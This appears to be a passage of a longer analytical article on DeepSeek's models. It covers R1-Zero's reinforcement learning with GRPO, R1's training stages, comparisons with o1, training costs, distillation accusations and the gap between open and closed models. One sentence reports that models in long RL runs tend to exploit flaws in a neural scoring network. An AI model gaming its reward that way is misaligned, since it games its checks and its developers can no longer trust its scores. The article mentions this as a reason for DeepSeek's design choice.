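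DeepSeek has kept V3's mixture-of-experts (MoE) design with only minor changes, but replaced its attention mechanism. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. V4 still balances its experts with a bias and a slight auxiliary loss, and its multi-token prediction is identical to V3's. DeepSeek dropped the rule that each token could be sent to at most four machines.

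MLA makes each token's cache entry smaller but still needs an entry for every token. V4's new attention also merges the entries of neighbouring tokens, as *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) explains. Some layers merge small groups and then attend to only the most relevant merged entries, while others merge much larger groups and attend to them all. With a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs a tenth of the cache that DeepSeek-V3.2, an updated V3, does. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from September, revises the attention again but still uses the standard DeepSeekMoE design.

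## What was new in R1, and did it replicate o1?

The main experiment in the R1 project was R1-Zero, the RL-only model that Amodei's essay leaves out. DeepSeek's earlier RL work had relied heavily on example solutions, which take a long time to collect. R1-Zero tested whether a model could learn to reason without them.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a short template that asked the model for its reasoning first, inside a pair of markers, and then its answer. The template deliberately gave no advice on how to reason. A program then rewarded each response for a correct answer and for keeping to the format. For math problems, it compared the final answer with the known solution, and for coding problems, it ran the model's code against tests. DeepSeek avoided scoring responses with a second neural network, because a model in a long RL run tends to exploit the scoring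 network's flaws.

To turn rewards into changes in the model, DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it had published in February 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, 16 in this case, and GRPO compares each answer with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_16)) / std(r_1, …, r_16)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and "std" is the standard deviation. A_i is the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the other 12 get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If only one answer were right, its advantage would be +3.87, so rare successes are reinforced most strongly.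 But if all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

Most developers had used an older algorithm, PPO, which needs an extra model, typically as large as the one being trained, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation. GRPO doesn't obviously produce a better model. In DeepSeek's own comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did much worse than GRPO with its usual settings but came close after careful tuning.

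V3-Base started at 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. After RL, R1-Zero scored 77.9% (the first version of the paper gave 71.0%). Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, though DeepSeek had not directly rewarded any of these changes. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared in the first 4,000 training steps and surged after step 8,000.

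### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. To make a model for the public, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of long reasoning examples. Many came from R1-Zero, and human annotators and V3 had rewritten them in a more natural style.
2. It repeated the RL used for R1-Zero, with an additional reward for staying in one language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance.
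3. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set.
4. It ran a last round of RL, which combined checkable problems with rewards for helpful and harmless answers.

R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, only two points above R1-Zero, so R1-Zero had already made most of the gain in mathematics. The added stages made more difference in programming. R1 solved 34% of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench, a test of competition-style coding, up from 17% for R1-Zero.

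### Did R1 match o1's results?

DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1 on 11 measures. Epoch AI counted six wins for o1 and five for R1, and considered this about as close as anyone could expect. Two of o1's wins are different ways of scoring the same programming contests, so on separate tests the result was five each. The margins favour o1, which led by 17 points on a test of obscure facts and by eight on Aider, a coding test, while R1's largest lead was 2.5 points. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because its researchers had trouble accessing o1 from China.

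Tests published after R1's training are a better check, because the answers can't have been in its training data. On the 2025 AIME, R1 scored 75% and o1 scored 80%.

R1 fell further behind on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports 15.8% for R1 and between 20.5% and 35% for o1, depending on how long o1 reasoned. The fairest comparison is with o1's 20.5%, because at its lowest reasoning setting o1 used about 7,000 tokens per puzzle, close to R1's 6,000. OpenAI's ordinary chat model, GPT-4o, scored 5%.

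Amodei's phrase "similar results" is therefore fair for mathematics and competitive programming, but somewhat generous to R1 elsewhere. OpenAI had also already announced a newer model, o3-preview, in December 2024. It scored 75.7% on the same puzzles even at its cheaper setting.

### Did DeepSeek copy o1's method?

DeepSeek could not copy o1's training method because OpenAI had disclosed little about it beyond the use of large-scale RL on the model's chain of thought. *o1 a technical primer*, an outside explainer, had to reconstruct the method from hints in the announcement and admitted that "we don't know exactly how o1 works".

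DeepSeek knew that a model like o1 was possible, but it still had to work out how to train one. It tried rewarding individual steps of the reasoning, but found it hard to define a step or to judge whether one was correct. It also tried tree search, which AlphaGo used to play Go, but text offers vastly more possible choices than a board game, and the method didn't lead to steady improvement. The method that worked was simpler than either. This weakens Amodei's argument that R1 was uninteresting because it was cheap to train. The final training run could be cheap because the researchers had already ruled out more complicated methods.

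Most of R1's techniques already existed. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces RL with automatically checkable rewards to two 2024 papers, DeepSeek's own DeepSeekMath and the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3. The day after R1's release, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, reviewed its training stages in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*. He considered the first two stages scaled-up versions of ideas already under discussion, and the last two stages new applications of known techniques. But he also thought the R1 paper marked a major transition, because research on reasoning models had until then lacked "a clear seminal paper".

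OpenAI's verdict was similar. Mark Chen, one of its research leaders, congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that it had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. If he is right, DeepSeek rediscovered those ideas on its own after OpenAI had found them. "Essentially replicates" gets that order right, but it makes the work sound more like copying than Chen's description does.

OpenAI was the first to build a model like o1, and DeepSeek was the first to publish a method for building one that performed about as well. To a rival lab that already knew the method, only OpenAI's achievement would be new. Anthropic may have already known it, since Amodei lists Anthropic among the companies that had found that this kind of RL worked. For almost everyone else, R1's paper was the first detailed account of the method.

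### Was R1-Zero the real advance?

ARC Prize made the best case against Amodei on the day his essay appeared, though not in reply to it. It argued that R1-Zero was "significantly more important than R1" because it needed no human-written reasoning. If people have to write or label the examples, their time limits how far the method can go. R1-Zero suggested that, wherever a program can check the answers, a laboratory could scale up training by adding problems and computing power. As evidence, ARC Prize cited R1-Zero's score of 14% on its puzzles, almost the same as R1's. It still thought SFT was necessary for reasoning in areas where a program can't check the answers.

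A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* asked whether R1-Zero was already obvious to the big labs or whether Amodei was deliberately playing it down. Outsiders can't tell which is true. DeepSeek claims only that R1-Zero was the first *open* research to show that RL alone can produce this kind of reasoning. Interconnects mentions rumours that OpenAI trained o1 in a similar way.

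Epoch AI was closer to Amodei's view, concluding that having a good, cheap and fast base model such as V3 was "most of the difficulty" in making the RL work. Under GRPO, the model has to get some attempts right for the training to have something to reinforce. A model that solves a type of problem 15.6% of the time will get two or three of its 16 attempts right on average. If it succeeds only 1% of the time, it will fail all 16 in about 85% of cases and learn nothing from them.

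DeepSeek's experiments support this. It first tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on the AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they got longer. RL worked only when DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and finally 671 billion parameters (V3-Base). With Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, more than 10,000 steps of RL produced an AIME score of 47.0%, far below R1-Zero's.

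But the same Qwen model scored 72.6% when DeepSeek fine-tuned it on R1's outputs instead. The smaller model could learn to reason well from examples, but it couldn't discover such good reasoning for itself. That discovery needed a strong base model, so R1's success depended on V3. But the RL stage also produced something valuable, because DeepSeek could pass the reasoning on to models unrelated to V3.

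Researchers have since argued about whether RL gives a model new abilities or draws out those it already has. To test this, they often let a model try each problem many times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models when given a few attempts, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise concludes that current RL mostly preserves the range of problems that a base model can solve. On this view, V3-Base already had most of R1's reasoning ability, and RL made it reliable.

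Other researchers object to the measure because a base model given hundreds of attempts can stumble on the right answer through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct, and finds an advantage for RL at any number of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reports that RL can combine simple skills into longer chains of reasoning that the base model did not produce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard RL tends to stay within the base model's limits, but argues that a carefully ordered set of problems can take a model beyond them.

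These experiments used other models, so they can't settle where R1-Zero's ability came from. Together with DeepSeek's own trials, they are good evidence that V3-Base contributed more to R1's performance than the RL did, but they don't show that V3 contained the newer idea. Even if RL only draws out existing ability, few people outside the leading laboratories knew in 2024 that such a simple method could draw out so much.

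### Was R1 "very cheap" to make?

Amodei's guess about R1's cost was right. The supplementary material to the peer-reviewed paper reports that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, and R1 on the same chips for about 80 hours. Generating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 GPU hours. The total is about 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour, around 5% of V3's reported cost. (The paper writes the number of chips as "64*8", which some reports misprinted as 648.)

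In January 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the cost at about $1 million. It didn't know how many answers the model generated per question in each training step, so it used 64, a figure from DeepSeek's earlier work. The real number was 16. Epoch had warned that this guess was the largest uncertainty in its calculation.

The $294,000 covers only the training runs and data for the two finished models. It excludes failed trials on small models, abandoned methods and preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips. V3's cost figure has similar omissions, so it is reasonable to use the two figures to compare training runs, but they are of little use for judging how much research each model required.

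### Did DeepSeek train R1 on OpenAI's outputs?

The week Amodei's essay came out, OpenAI told the Financial Times it had proof that DeepSeek had used its models for distillation, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence", but Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details. AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025) reported that OpenAI had not disclosed specific evidence either. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, credited DeepSeek with new ideas built on other people's published work.

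DeepSeek published its answer in September 2025, alongside the peer-reviewed version of its paper. Its researchers had already told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3-Base was trained on web pages, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, couldn't be completely sure, but he said other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1 suggested that DeepSeek's training method was good enough without OpenAI's examples.

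DeepSeek also applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which can't have learned from o1 because Alibaba released it in August 2024, a month before o1-preview. After RL, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. This shows that the method works without any text from o1, but the test doesn't measure how much such text might have helped V3-Base.

OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it through ChatGPT. R1-Zero imitated no examples during its RL, so OpenAI's outputs could most obviously have influenced it through V3-Base's pretraining data. If those outputs did help, the admission would count against V3, the model Amodei praised, at least as much as against R1.

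In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quoted an American official who considered distillation the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A general accusation made 20 months after R1's release is weak evidence about how DeepSeek trained R1, but it is more relevant to what Chinese laboratories have achieved since.

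### Who took up R1's method?

R1 influenced research widely. By September 2025, users had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, more than any other open-weight model. Sun told Scientific American that almost all of that year's work on RL in language models "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another", and Tunstall said it had "kick-started a revolution". *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of what RL changes inside a model, describes GRPO as a prominent algorithm for training reasoning models and uses it in its experiments.

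Amodei was judging R1's innovation and engineering, not its influence. Researchers could build on R1 because DeepSeek published the method and the weights, and they would have had the same reason to do so even if OpenAI had known all of it a year earlier. But so many people in the field changed what they were working on after reading the paper that it is hard to call it uninteresting.

### Could several companies make good reasoning models only "temporarily"?

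Amodei wrote that it was "temporarily the case that several companies can produce good reasoning models", and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending on RL rose. He was right that several companies could produce them at the time. Interconnects noted that Moonshot AI released another reasoning model, Kimi 1.5, on the same day as R1.

The forecast is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as "good". A week later, Amodei told ChinaTalk that multiple companies would now make models of that quality very cheaply, while multiple companies, "including probably DeepSeek", would spend much more on stronger ones. So he presumably meant that only a few companies would be able to keep up with the best models.

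On that reading, the gap between open-weight and closed models is a rough test, since Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap was smallest around R1's release. By 2026 the gap was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) calculated a gap of about three months on 3 December, with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model.

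So R1 does seem to have arrived when catching up was unusually easy, as Amodei thought. But nearly two years later, companies outside the leading American laboratories were still producing strong reasoning models only a few months behind the best, which doesn't fit "rapidly". Raschka's figure leaves out models the American laboratories haven't released, so the real gap may be wider. It also doesn't show how the followers kept up. If they did it mainly by training on American models' outputs, Amodei could still be right that few companies can afford to develop such models independently.
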